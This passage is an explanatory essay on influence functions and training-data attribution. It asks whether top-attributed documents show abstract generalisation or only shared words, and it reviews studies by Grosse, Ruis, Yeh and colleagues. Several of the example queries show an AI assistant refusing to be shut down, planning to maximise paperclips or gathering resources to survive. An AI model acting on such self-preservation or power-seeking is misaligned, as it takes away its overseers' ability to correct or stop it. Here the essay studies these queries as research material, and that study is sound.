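# Controlling for lexical overlap when claiming abstract training-data influence

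## What an influence score measures, and what "abstract" means

Training-data attribution traces a language model's output back to texts in its training data. A typical method takes one output and gives each of a large number of training documents an influence score, which estimates how much adding or removing that document would change the model's behaviour on that output. Researchers then sort the documents by score and read the ones at the top.

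Researchers hope to learn from influence scores how a model generalises. Anthropic reasoned in *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) that if a model answered by splicing together pieces of its training text, the top documents would express nearly identical thoughts, whereas top documents related to the answer only by theme would be a sign that the model had acquired higher-level concepts. But texts on the same theme usually share words too, so a score that tracked words would rank many of the same documents at the top as a score that tracked meaning. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what goes into the score.

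### Tokens, loss and gradients

A language model works on tokens, short strings that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a run of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a large model has billions. Training means adjusting them. For each training text one computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted it:

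$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta)$$

Here $z$ is the text, $z_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, has one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss on this text. Stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training procedure, updates the parameters by $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, the gradient is too, which is how individual shared words affect an influence score.

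Training usually has two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a huge and mixed body of text. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 8 billion parameters pretrained with two passes over 365 million English web texts, about 160 billion tokens. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller amount of chosen material, such as conversations or human judgements of answers, and can turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant.

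In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the best-known application of the method to large models, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) took many of their outputs from a fine-tuned assistant but computed the scores on smaller models that had only been pretrained. They point out that such scores help explain how a response entered the model's initial repertoire, but not why the finished assistant gave that response instead of another.

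### The formula and its counterfactual

When a model takes one training step on a document $z_m$, its loss on other text also changes, because the same parameters are used for both. To a first approximation, the loss on the other text falls by the learning rate $\eta$ times the dot product of the loss gradients for the two texts. The step therefore improves the prediction of the other text when the dot product is positive and worsens it when the dot product is negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, derives one of the simpler attribution methods from this single step.

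Influence functions extend the idea from one training step to the whole of training. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts them from robust statistics to estimate how a model's predictions would change if a training point had been absent. Leave-one-out retraining measures this directly by deleting the document, training again and comparing the results, but it takes too much compute to repeat for millions of documents. Influence functions instead use calculus to estimate how the best parameters would shift if the document had a tiny extra weight in the training objective. With $n$ documents in the training set, deleting one corresponds to an extra weight of $-1/n$ and adding a second copy to $+1/n$. Because the approximation is linear, the two estimated effects are equal in size and opposite in sign, so one score gives both.

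For a language model the thing to explain is a query, usually a prompt together with the completion the model gave. Writing $f(\theta)$ for the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, the influence of document $z_m$ is

$$I(z_m) = \nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \bigl(-\nabla L(z_m,\theta)\bigr)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The document gradient, with its minus sign, is the direction in which training on the document pushes the parameters. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang describe its inverse, $H^{-1}$, as the "resistance" of the other training points. It shrinks the push in directions that would worsen the model's fit to many other documents, and enlarges it in directions that the rest of the data hardly constrains. The query gradient $\nabla f$ is the direction that would make the completion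 more likely, so the score is high when the adjusted push points in a similar direction.

The middle term can change which document scores higher, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model has two parameters and the query gradient is (1, 1). Document A pushes the parameters by (2, 0) and document B by (0, 0.5). Without any curvature, A scores 2 and B scores 0.5. Now suppose the curvature is 10 along the first parameter, on which most of the training data depends, and 0.5 along the second. Dividing each push by its curvature gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 1. The correction discounts whatever most documents have in common, but it does not similarly discount an unusual word that the query shares with only a few of them.

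If a document has an influence of 1, adding a copy of it to the training set would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues found values above 0.1 (a rise in probability of roughly a tenth) to be rare, and no document reached 1 for the eight queries whose distributions they plotted. A completion of a few sentences contains far more information than that, so they concluded that the model had learned it from a great many documents together. This is a reason for caution when someone presents the top-attributed documents, those with the highest scores, as the source of a behaviour. Scores can also be negative, which *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) describes, for text models, as meaning that removing the document would make the model more confident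 in its prediction.

### How well the estimate holds up

The shortcut works on simple models. Koh and Liang found that predicted changes closely matched actual changes for a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits. But their derivation assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters. Large neural networks have many equally good settings, and engineers normally stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum.

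Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the score more locally, as describing how the parameters would move if one improved the fit to this document while keeping the model close to its present outputs and parameters. They replace $H$ in the formula with a better-behaved approximation plus a small constant, so that the inverse always exists. They expect the score to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They also computed gradients only for the model's multilayer perceptrons, which hold most of the parameters, and left out the attention layers, through which tokens exchange information.

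Leave-one-out retraining can be a poor measure of influence. If the training data holds several near-copies of a text, deleting one will change almost nothing, even though the copies together matter a good deal. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. The outcome also varies with the random choices made in each training run.

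Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they did poorly on most. The researchers attribute this to approximation error, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning and, more fundamentally, the definition of influence, since a change in parameters need not come with a change in behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, reached a milder conclusion. They trained small models with and without chosen parts of the data and checked whether the scores pointed to those parts. The top documents were relevant on average, but many did not contain the property being tested.

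Lexical overlap, the words or tokens that a query and a document share, is a separate problem. Even if influence scores matched retraining exactly, each score would belong to a whole document, with its words, subject, tone and layout, and would not show which of these caused the influence. Koh and Liang also derived a finer counterfactual, which estimates how the prediction would change if one replaced a training document with an altered version of it. The estimate is the difference between the two versions' scores, up to a constant, and they note that it suits discrete data such as text. Rewording a document and scoring it again is one way to make this comparison.

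### Four ways of computing the score

Nobody can invert a table with billions of rows and columns, so practical methods differ mostly in what they put in its place.

- Gradient similarity leaves the curvature out and multiplies the query gradient by the document gradient. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, adds up these products over several checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different moments of training.
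- TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*, treats the model as if it were linear in its parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, corrects for correlations among them and averages over several trained models.
- EK-FAC, the choice of Grosse and colleagues, approximates the curvature layer by layer with pairs of much smaller matrices and then adjusts their scale. K-FAC is the same method without the final adjustment.
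- TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, also compresses the gradients, corrects them for their typical size and for a curvature estimate that draws on the queries as well as the training data, and then scales each one to length one.

Scaling gradients to length one keeps documents with unusually large gradients from dominating every list of top results, but it turns the score into a cosine similarity, so a value of 1 no longer means a 2.7-fold rise in probability. It can also favour very short texts, in which a single mention of a name makes up much of the gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect this is why bare datelines ("Buenos Aires, October 23.") appear among their top results.

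Park and colleagues proposed judging influence methods by training models on random subsets of the data and checking whether the summed scores predict how the outputs differ. They consider looking through the top documents by eye a useful sanity check, but often subjective and unreliable. Most claims about abstraction still rely on this kind of inspection.

### What a document can share with a query

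That reading is less subjective if one specifies the relation between the document and the query. The simplest relation is verbatim text, where the document contains all or much of the query word for word. Another is shared vocabulary, where the same words appear in a text about something else. In one of Grosse and colleagues' queries, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would prefer to "continue existing". For their smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the top documents included a history of the Anglican church in colonial America and a commentary on Israeli coalition politics. Both contain the word "existing", but neither is about machines or dying.

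Two texts share a topic when they cover the same subject matter or the same people and places. A shared topic is hard to classify because texts on the same topic also share vocabulary. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts such as which city is the capital of France, many of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris. These sentences are related to the fact but do not state it.

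Documents can also share a procedure with the query, meaning they apply the same method to different material. In Anthropic's example of a math word problem, the top document for the small model shared the word "clip" with the problem but was otherwise unrelated, while the top document for a 52-billion-parameter model explained the reasoning for a similar problem. A shared disposition is broader still. The document shows the same general tendency as the output, such as flattery, malice or a wish to go on existing, whatever the setting.

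Shared format is the relation readers most easily overlook. Two texts may both be dialogues, multiple-choice questions or sentences built on the same template. Before Chang and colleagues included the queries in their curvature estimate, their top results often included documents that largely matched the task's template. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise found sentences that contained the phrase "capital of" but neither of the places in question. Shared format can be mistaken for shared vocabulary when a template has fixed wording, and for shared disposition when, say, all the pleading in a corpus happens in dialogue.

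Influence is abstract if it comes from shared meaning, procedure or disposition and remains when the shared words are changed, removed or matched. A document's appearance does not establish what its score depends on. For example, a moving passage about fear of death may rank highly because it contains the words "do not want to".

### Four documents and one query

In an invented example, a model produces the sentence "I do not want to be switched off", and a researcher scores four training documents against it.

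| Document | Text | Words shared with the query | Expresses a wish to go on existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot story | "I do not want to be switched off tonight," the robot said. | all eight | yes |
| Prisoner's plea | "Spare me, my lord. Let me see one more spring." | none | yes |
| Pump manual | Do not switch off the pump while the valve is open. | "do", "not", "off" and a form of "switch" | no |
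| Recipe | Fold the egg whites into the batter and bake for forty minutes. | none | no |

The robot story ranks first. That fits the explanation that the model picked up something like a survival instinct from science fiction, but it fits equally well if the score only tracks shared words. If the story has a 95 per cent chance of ranking first under either explanation, seeing it there multiplies the odds between them by 95/95, which is one, so the researcher knows no more than before. Deleting the story and retraining would not distinguish them either, because the sentence would presumably become less likely whether the model had learned the wording or the desire to survive.

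The prisoner's plea shares the query's meaning but not its words. The pump manual is a decoy, a document that shares the query's words or format but not its meaning. If influence scores depend on words, the manual should rank high and the plea should score about the same as the recipe, which is the unrelated baseline. If they depend on meaning, the plea should rank high and the manual low. If, for example, the plea has a 60 per cent chance of a high rank on the meaning account and a 5 per cent chance on the word account, finding it near the top multiplies the odds in favour of meaning by twelve. Both documents may score well above the recipe, in which case words and meaning both play a part and the researcher has to ask how much each contributes.

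In real cases, lexical overlap is a matter of degree. Grosse and colleagues scored training passages of 512 tokens, and hardly any English passage of that length lacks "do", "not" and "to". Researchers therefore use measures such as BM25, a search score that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The plea's rank could also reflect format, because both it and the query are first-person direct speech. Checking this would require further documents, perhaps a third-person account of a man clinging to life and a first-person speech by someone who is content.

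The plea also has to be in the candidate pool, the set of documents that receive a score. To save computation, Grosse and colleagues at first kept only the 10,000 passages with the greatest word overlap for each query. A filter like that would remove the prisoner's plea before any gradients were computed, and influence would appear to depend on shared words whatever the model had learned. They warn of this bias, and for most of their experiments they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages instead.

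If the corpus contains no suitable plea or manual, a researcher can write one. Garima and colleagues note that researchers can validly score a text that was not in the training data, as long as they interpret the score as the effect the text would have had if training had included it.

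## The case that large models draw on abstractly related documents

Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced a 52-billion-parameter model's refusal to be shut down. The most influential passage they print comes from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The next describes a man dying of thirst in a desert who expects a snake to kill him. Neither shares much wording with the refusal, but both are about wanting to survive. From many comparisons like this, they concluded that "larger models consistently generalize at a more abstract level than smaller models".

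Two findings support their case beyond the striking examples. If the model had assembled the refusal from memorized sentences, a search of its training data should have found them. Their search found none, although the same kind of search easily found the sources of famous quotations. The shared themes also appeared only in larger models. When they scored a much smaller model by the same method on the same query, the top passages shared words with the refusal and little else. If the formula itself favoured shared words or shared themes, it would probably do so at every model size.

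### The same queries on four models

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously analysed this way had about 300 million. Their queries ranged from simple facts and famous quotations to code, maths problems, translation and role-play. The table describes passages they chose to illustrate the smallest and the largest model, and gives each passage's influence score.

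| Query | Passage for the 810-million-parameter model | Passage for the 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant rejects a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as "a race to the bottom" | Remarks on parody that contain "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | Advice on designing the goals of AI agents, with a cleaning robot as the example (0.126) |
| A joke account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | A post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions (2.570) | Satire in which Brexit splits up the villages of a Scottish island (0.096) |
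| A word problem about selling clips | A legal text about clips on an elevator (0.411) | A worked calculation of how many friends people have on average (0.081) |
| A binary search program with variables named A, B and C | Text that repeats A, B and C (0.149) | A binary search program in Java (0.015) |
| A plan for making as many paperclips as possible | The word "paper" over and over (0.910) | An essay on machines that might become self-aware (0.075) |
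| "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" | A textbook passage that names the index (0.122) | Economics questions and answers that name the index (0.055) |

These passages did not always rank first for the large model. The calculation about friends ranked second, behind a trigonometry problem, while the Java program ranked third and the essay on self-aware machines fourth. But the contrast between the models continues further down the lists. For the Bieber query, all of the small model's top 50 passages contained keywords such as "Nickelback", while the large model's top 50 consisted of political satire, fake news and parodies. English passages also had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of a query in larger models. Simple facts are the exception to the trend, since even the smallest model's top passages often stated the answer.

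Grosse and colleagues also hired crowdworkers, told them nothing about the experiment, and asked them to summarise the top few passages for seven queries and explain how they related to the query. The crowdworkers found most of the passages relevant. This is a useful check on the researchers' own reading, but it doesn't rule out lexical overlap, because a relevant passage can also share many words with the query.

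The scores in the table are much lower for the large model. Taken at face value, an influence of 2.57 means that one more copy of the Nickelback post would make the Bieber joke about thirteen times as likely. One more copy of the Brexit satire would make it only about 10 per cent more likely. These examples suggest that influence is spread more thinly in the large model.

However, part of the trend may arise because many of the completions came from an assistant larger than any of the four models. A small model presumably assigns a very low probability to a word like "Nickelback" in that place, and low-probability words have large gradients. Because the query gradient is a sum over tokens, a few such words could dominate it, and the top passages would then be those that contain them, so the small model's lists would partly reflect how badly it predicted another model's text. Grosse and colleagues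 say they are unsure how far their conclusions carry over to the assistant that wrote the answers.

Unless they say otherwise, their lists also omit passages whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They split each passage's score among its tokens and measured concentration with a ratio that equals $1/\sqrt{k}$ when $k$ tokens contribute equally. Their cut-off of 2/3 lies between the values for two tokens (0.71) and three (0.58). They say it is still an open question whether such passages result from errors in the algorithm or from real influence. If the influence is real, this rule removes many of the passages that match the query on only a word or two, which makes the printed lists look more thematic than the raw scores.

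### Two ways of searching the corpus

The top-ranked passages also depend on which passages receive a score. Computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts.

One was the word-overlap filter that narrowed the candidate pool to 10,000 passages per query. Known as TF-IDF, it is a simplified form of BM25 and adds up a weight for the tokens that a passage shares with the query. The weight of a token $t$ is

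$$\mathrm{IDF}(t) = \log\left(\frac{C - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5} + 1\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of passages in the corpus and $n_t$ is the number that contain the token. In a corpus of 10 million passages, a token that occurs in half of them weighs about 0.7 and one that occurs in a thousand weighs about 9.2, so one rare shared word counts for as much as thirteen common ones.

A pool chosen this way is good for detecting copying. If a model repeated a memorised sentence, even with some rewording, it would have learned the sentence from passages with many of the same words, and the filter favours such passages. Grosse and colleagues examined numerous assistant answers and, apart from famous quotations, found no clear case in which the model had copied an entire sentence or followed the flow of ideas of a whole paragraph.

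The filter is much less useful as evidence of abstraction. For the shutdown query, it selected a comic dialogue in which the body, brain and bowels of a chronically ill person struggle through a bad day. The passage is plausibly about endurance, but it entered the pool because it shares words with the query, so its high score does not show that a theme can have influence without shared words.

The other shortcut was to score a large unfiltered sample. A training passage's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so the researchers compressed the query gradients to fit many in memory at once, then computed each passage's gradient once for all of them. To decide how many passages to scan, they fitted a curve to the highest scores. They estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million random passages would contain ten as influential as the filter's top ten, and they scanned at least twice that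 many.

The passage about the man in the desert came from this unfiltered pool, so its high rank is better evidence of abstraction than the comic dialogue's. But a random sample can overstate abstraction. If the corpus contained a single forum post almost identical to the shutdown refusal, the sample would probably miss it, and the most influential passages left would be thematic ones. Using both searches partly addresses this problem, because the filter is likely to find the post if it exists.

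Grosse and colleagues also checked that the unfiltered scan could recognise memorised text. They chose six queries that the assistant completes with well-known passages, such as the Gettysburg Address and the opening line of *Anna Karenina*. At every model size, the top 100 results all contained nearly identical text. The lack of such matches for ordinary answers is therefore evidence against blatant copying, at least. Shared words produce high scores even in the largest model when it has memorised them.

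Together, the two searches are good evidence that the assistant was not reciting. They don't show whether passages it did not copy score highly because of their theme or because of the vocabulary that comes with it.

### Wording in the outer layers, themes in the middle

EK-FAC works layer by layer, so an influence score splits into one contribution from each layer of the network. Across the top 500 passages for each of 50 queries, influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly through the layers, but individual queries had distinct profiles. Most influence came from the upper layers, near the output, for memorised quotations and simple facts, and from the middle layers for maths, code and translation. For role-play, influence came mainly from the middle layers, with some from both ends.

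Grosse and colleagues then re-ranked the 10,000 most influential passages for a query using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. In one query, an assistant said it wanted to become "super intelligent" and gather resources "in order to survive and thrive". The top passage for the upper layers was a business text about organisations that "survive and thrive", and the top passage for the lower layers was speculation about "superintelligent" fake video. The top passage for the middle layers explained why a robot sent to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch.

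In another context, they suggest a mechanism that would help to explain this. A network represents the words it has already read in increasingly abstract form from the bottom layers upwards, and works out its exact prediction of the next word in the top layers. If that is right, wording should matter most in the bottom and top layers. Anthropic describes the middle layers as generalising at a thematic level.

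The layer results are suggestive because the query and candidate passages stay the same and only the part of the network changes. However, they do not cleanly separate words from meaning. The coffee-robot passage also contains the words "super intelligent". For the inflation query, Grosse and colleagues point out that the top middle-layer passage lacks the phrase "Consumer Price Index" and discusses several economic indicators. But it includes the headings "Consumer Confidence" and "Housing Prices" and mentions a "Home Price Index", so it contains all three words of the answer. Influence in the middle layers seems not to require an exact phrase match, which is a weaker form of abstraction than influence without shared words.

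### Controls on wording in the 2023 study

The strongest test of wording in this study uses invented facts. Grosse and colleagues wrote a series of training sentences related to the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and scored each sentence's influence on it. Rewording the fact preserved the influence as long as the name came after the description. Changing the meaning reduced the influence, and removing the name brought it almost to zero. For these sentences, then, the score was not simply a count of shared words.

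Sentences with the order reversed, such as "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", had much less influence. Deleting everything about the presidency made no further difference, so only the effect of the name remained. Likewise, on an English-to-Mandarin query, sentences that put Mandarin before English had at most a tenth of the influence they had with English first. Someone who had learned the fact would recognise it in either direction, so these results count against a generous reading of "abstract". Grosse and colleagues add that real training might generalise across word order in ways the scores miss.

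The researchers also controlled for overlap in the binary search query by replacing its informative variable names with single letters. The large model's Java result therefore cannot have ranked highly because of a shared informative name, although programs in the two languages still share symbols and keywords such as "while" and "return".

The queries behind the boldest claims, such as shutdown and paperclips, have no similar control. The researchers judged overlap by reading the passages. They did not count shared words at each model size, compare the rankings with those of a plain word search, or test decoys, such as a passage about a contented computer in the style of the Hal story. Even the famous Hal match shares some phrasing with its query. The computer in the story says "I enjoy working with human beings", and the query contains "I enjoy living and learning". The researchers acknowledge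 that most of their analysis identifies influential passages, and that they would need to change the passages experimentally to find out which aspects were influential.

### Procedures instead of answers

The contrast is sharper in mathematics, because a method of solution can be separated from the numbers in any one problem. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model solves a problem by retrieving a stored answer or by applying a procedure learned from other examples. A model that retrieves answers would rely heavily on a few specific documents, whereas for a model that applies a procedure, many documents would each contribute a little, and contribute similarly to every problem of the same kind.

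The researchers studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and computed EK-FAC scores for a random sample of 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens). Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, with the reasoning questions split evenly between two types of problem. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. They chose types of problem that the models got right at least 80 per cent of the time.

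For every pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues then computed the correlation between the two sets of 5 million scores. Pairs of the same reasoning type often correlated positively in three of the four combinations of model and task, most strongly for slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions did not, and neither did reasoning questions of different types. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with another that used different numbers. The size of the correlations and which questions show them matter more than the very small p-values they report, since with 5 million documents even a correlation of about 0.0025 reaches their threshold.

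Slope questions resemble each other in wording as well as in method, so the correlation could come from shared vocabulary. To check for this, Ruis and colleagues wrote ten control questions for each model that looked like reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" They wrote ten more that looked like factual questions but supplied the fact in the prompt. The control questions mostly did not correlate. This is the best overlap control in either study because it keeps much of the question's wording but removes the procedure.

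The controls do not separate shared procedure from shared phrasing. The influence score covers the whole answer, including the working. The slope answer that Ruis and colleagues print lists the coordinates, calculates the differences in x and y, and then takes a ratio, while the control answers contain no such steps. A correlation between two worked answers might therefore come partly from their common phrasing. After examining individual questions, the researchers thought that the procedure accounted for most of the correlation and the formatting of the steps for some of it. A control with the same layout and phrases but a different calculation would have tested this directly.

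### Where the answers turned up

Ruis and colleagues also looked for documents that stated the answer. They used a larger language model to help search the top 500 documents for each question (the top 0.01 per cent) and checked the hits by hand. They found the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one, whose factual questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found two answers for the smaller model and none for the larger one, even though they also counted cases in which different documents supplied the separate steps.

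The answers may be missing from the top-ranked documents because they were not in the sample. To check, the researchers searched part of the sample outside the top 500. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found lower-ranked documents containing the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3. Those documents share numbers and symbols with the query, so their low rank is evidence against the idea that any exact match gets a high score. For slopes and linear equations, however, the search found answers to only three steps in total, so the absence of answers from the top of those lists is much weaker evidence.

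The documents with the highest influence scores for slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope. Such documents appeared in the larger model's top 100 for all 20 questions and in the smaller model's for 16. One was a JavaScript function that subtracts the coordinates and divides, and another was a multiple-choice question about the formula. Code was overrepresented in general. The programming site StackExchange supplied about ten times as many of the top-scoring documents as chance would predict. It was overrepresented to a similar degree among the documents with the most negative scores, so code seems to affect these answers strongly in both directions.

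Influence per unit of information in the answer was usually lower for reasoning than for facts, and it varied less from question to question. Ruis and colleagues took this to mean that the models generalise from a broader set of documents when they reason. In the larger model, however, the top documents accounted for a somewhat bigger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. The researchers suggest this may be noise, and note that for the most extreme question the top document was unrelated to the prompt.

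### Caveats to the procedural reading

Li and colleagues doubt that influence functions work on language models, which would undermine both studies if they are right. Ruis and colleagues offer some evidence that the method works. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 and trained again. Accuracy was 57 per cent when they removed examples at random and 38 per cent when they removed those with the highest influence scores. This supports the claim that high-scoring examples matter for accuracy in fine-tuning, but the experiment did not test pretraining or show why those examples matter.

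They consider the sample the most important limitation. The models may have learned to reason from rare documents that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed, in which case the answers might rank highly in a search of the full corpus. The researchers think this is unlikely because the top documents are so relevant, the correlations so consistent and the control questions so different, and because it would be odd for a model to depend on rare texts for simple subtraction and multiplication. They also ignored the influence of fine-tuning data and, like Grosse and colleagues, left out the attention layers. Their finding covers transfer between problems of one type, not a general ability to reason, and they describe it as evidence rather than proof.

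A different kind of experiment gives some support to their general idea. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), researchers first trained language models on abstract, structured data from simple algorithmic tasks, then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The first stage improved results in the second. "Procedural" has a different sense here, since the data come from artificial tasks and not from web pages that explain a method. The experiment is still relevant because the early data shared little meaning or ordinary vocabulary with the later texts. A model can evidently carry something useful from one body of text to another without many shared words.

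Ruis and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the models were retrieving finished answers to the slope questions, but they don't show how much of the JavaScript function's influence came from its arithmetic and how much from the word "slope". The function carries out the right procedure, but it also contains the comment "Calculate the slope" and the same x and y coordinates as the model's answer. The researchers did not compare their rankings with a plain word search, or reword the questions or documents and score them again.

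## The case that influence scores mostly follow shared words

A sceptic would say the JavaScript function probably ranked highly for Ruis and colleagues' slope questions because it contains the word "slope". An influence score is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each text, and a pair of identical tokens can add to that sum more easily than a pair of related ones. This argument rests on how gradients are calculated, so it can be made without experimental results.

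### From gradients to pairs of tokens

Most of a language model's parameters sit in linear layers. At each token position, a linear layer receives a list of numbers $a$, the input activation, multiplies it by a table of weights $W$ and passes on the result $h = Wa$. Every position affects the loss through its own $h$, so the gradient for $W$ has one term per position:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_s g_s\, a_s^{\top}$$

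Here $g_s$ is the output gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's output at position $s$. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, use this formula to split influence scores among tokens. Each entry of $g_s a_s^{\top}$ is one number from $g_s$ times one number from $a_s$. To compare two texts, one multiplies the corresponding entries of their gradients and adds up the results. The sum then rearranges into

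$$\nabla_W L \cdot \nabla_W L' = \sum_s \sum_t (g_s \cdot g'_t)\,(a_s \cdot a'_t)$$

where the dashes mark the second text. Every position in one text meets every position in the other, and each pair contributes an output match times an input match. The input match is high if the layer receives similar activations at both positions. The output match is high if the same change in the layer's output would improve both predictions. If either is zero, the pair contributes nothing.

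This is the gradient similarity score for one layer. Adding K-FAC's curvature estimate keeps the same form, because K-FAC adjusts the two matches separately before multiplying them. EK-FAC's extra rescaling mixes the two adjustments, but its score is still a sum over pairs of tokens.

### Embedding, middle and output layers

The embedding layer is the table in which the network looks up a vector for each token. Written as a linear layer, its input is a list with a one in the token's slot and zeros everywhere else. The match between two tokens' inputs is therefore 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, so "dog" matches "puppy" no better than it matches "the". Two texts with no tokens in common have zero influence on each other through this layer, even if they mean the same thing.

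The output layer sits at the other end and turns the last activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Its output gradient is the list of predicted probabilities, with one subtracted in the slot of the token that actually came next. If the next tokens in the two texts are $y$ and $y'$, and the predicted probabilities are $p$ and $p'$, the output match is

$$g \cdot g' = [y = y'] + \sum_v p(v)\,p'(v) - p(y') - p'(y)$$

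The bracket equals 1 if the next tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. When they differ, the match is usually small or negative, because training the model to continue with one word takes probability away from the others. A document that makes the same point with a synonym can therefore lower the score where the two texts agree in meaning.

Meaning can affect influence scores more in the middle layers. There, attention has mixed in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at a word depends on its context. Two different words in similar contexts can therefore have similar activations and a high input match. A sceptic would reply that the same word in a similar context presumably matches even better.

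An invented example shows how much depends on the layers. In the query, a machine says it is afraid of being switched off, and the position of interest is where the model has read "switched" and must predict "off". Document A is about a man who switched off a radio, so the model must again predict "off" after "switched". Document B is about a robot that dreaded being shut down, so the model must predict "down" after "shut".

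Suppose the activations have two entries, one for stopping a device and one for fear. They are (1, 2) for the query, (1, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B, so the input match is 1 for A and 3 for B. For simplicity, the same activations enter the middle and output layers. The vocabulary contains only "off", "down" and "up", with predicted probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the query, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for A and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) for B. The output layer's formula then gives an output match of 0.30 for A and −0.26 for B. In the other two layers, both documents have the same output match, so only the inputs differ.

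| Layer | Document A (same words) | Document B (same meaning) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 |
| Middle | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.20 |
| Output | 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 | 3 × (−0.26) = −0.78 |
| Total | 1.20 | 0.42 |

The radio story's total score is almost three times the robot story's, but in the middle layer alone, the robot story scores three times as high as the radio story.

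### Scores that leave out the outer layers

Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues scored only the multilayer perceptrons, leaving out the embedding and output layers, the two places where identical tokens have a built-in advantage. One reason to do so is that the embedding table has a row for every token in the vocabulary, and its curvature is too large to compute. But the choice probably makes literal repetition look less important than it is for the whole model. Some of the abstraction in their results may come from this choice, but it is hard to know how much without scores for the omitted layers.

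Grosse and colleagues excluded the embedding layer from their scores for every model, which also limits what a sceptic can claim. The one-zero rule for identical tokens therefore can't explain the word overlap they found for their smallest model, and the choice of layers can't explain the contrast between small and large models.

The lowest perceptrons may still behave somewhat like the embedding layer, because their input is mostly the token's own vector. That would fit Grosse and colleagues' layer-by-layer results.

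### When the same word counts differently

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, turned the embedding layer's dependence on identical tokens into a method. They apply TracIn to the embedding layer alone, so the score is a sum over the words that two texts share:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{both texts}} G_w \cdot G'_w$$

$G_w$ is the loss gradient for word $w$'s row of the embedding table, summed over the word's occurrences in the text. Yeh and colleagues call each term the word gradient similarity.

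They tested the method on classifiers built from BERT, a language model often fine-tuned to label texts. For each test text, they removed the training texts with the highest scores, retrained the classifier and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell. On toxic comments, the average fall was 0.100 for the embedding score and 0.013 for TracIn on the last layer. On news topics, the falls were 0.166 and 0.021. Even a cruder score based on TF-IDF word overlap produced larger falls than the last layer, at 0.067 on toxic comments and 0.090 on news topics.

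This is good evidence that shared words can carry real influence, because the classifiers got worse when the overlapping texts were removed. However, the crude score had almost no effect (0.004) on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A single "not" can reverse the answer in this task, so word overlap is a poor guide to which training examples are relevant. A version of the embedding score that kept only the ten largest word gradients in each text produced a fall of 0.198 on the same task.

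Yeh and colleagues use invented examples to show that the gradients reflect this. They start with the premise "I think he is very annoying" and the hypothesis "I do not like him", which follows from it. They compute the word gradient similarity of "not" between this example and three others.

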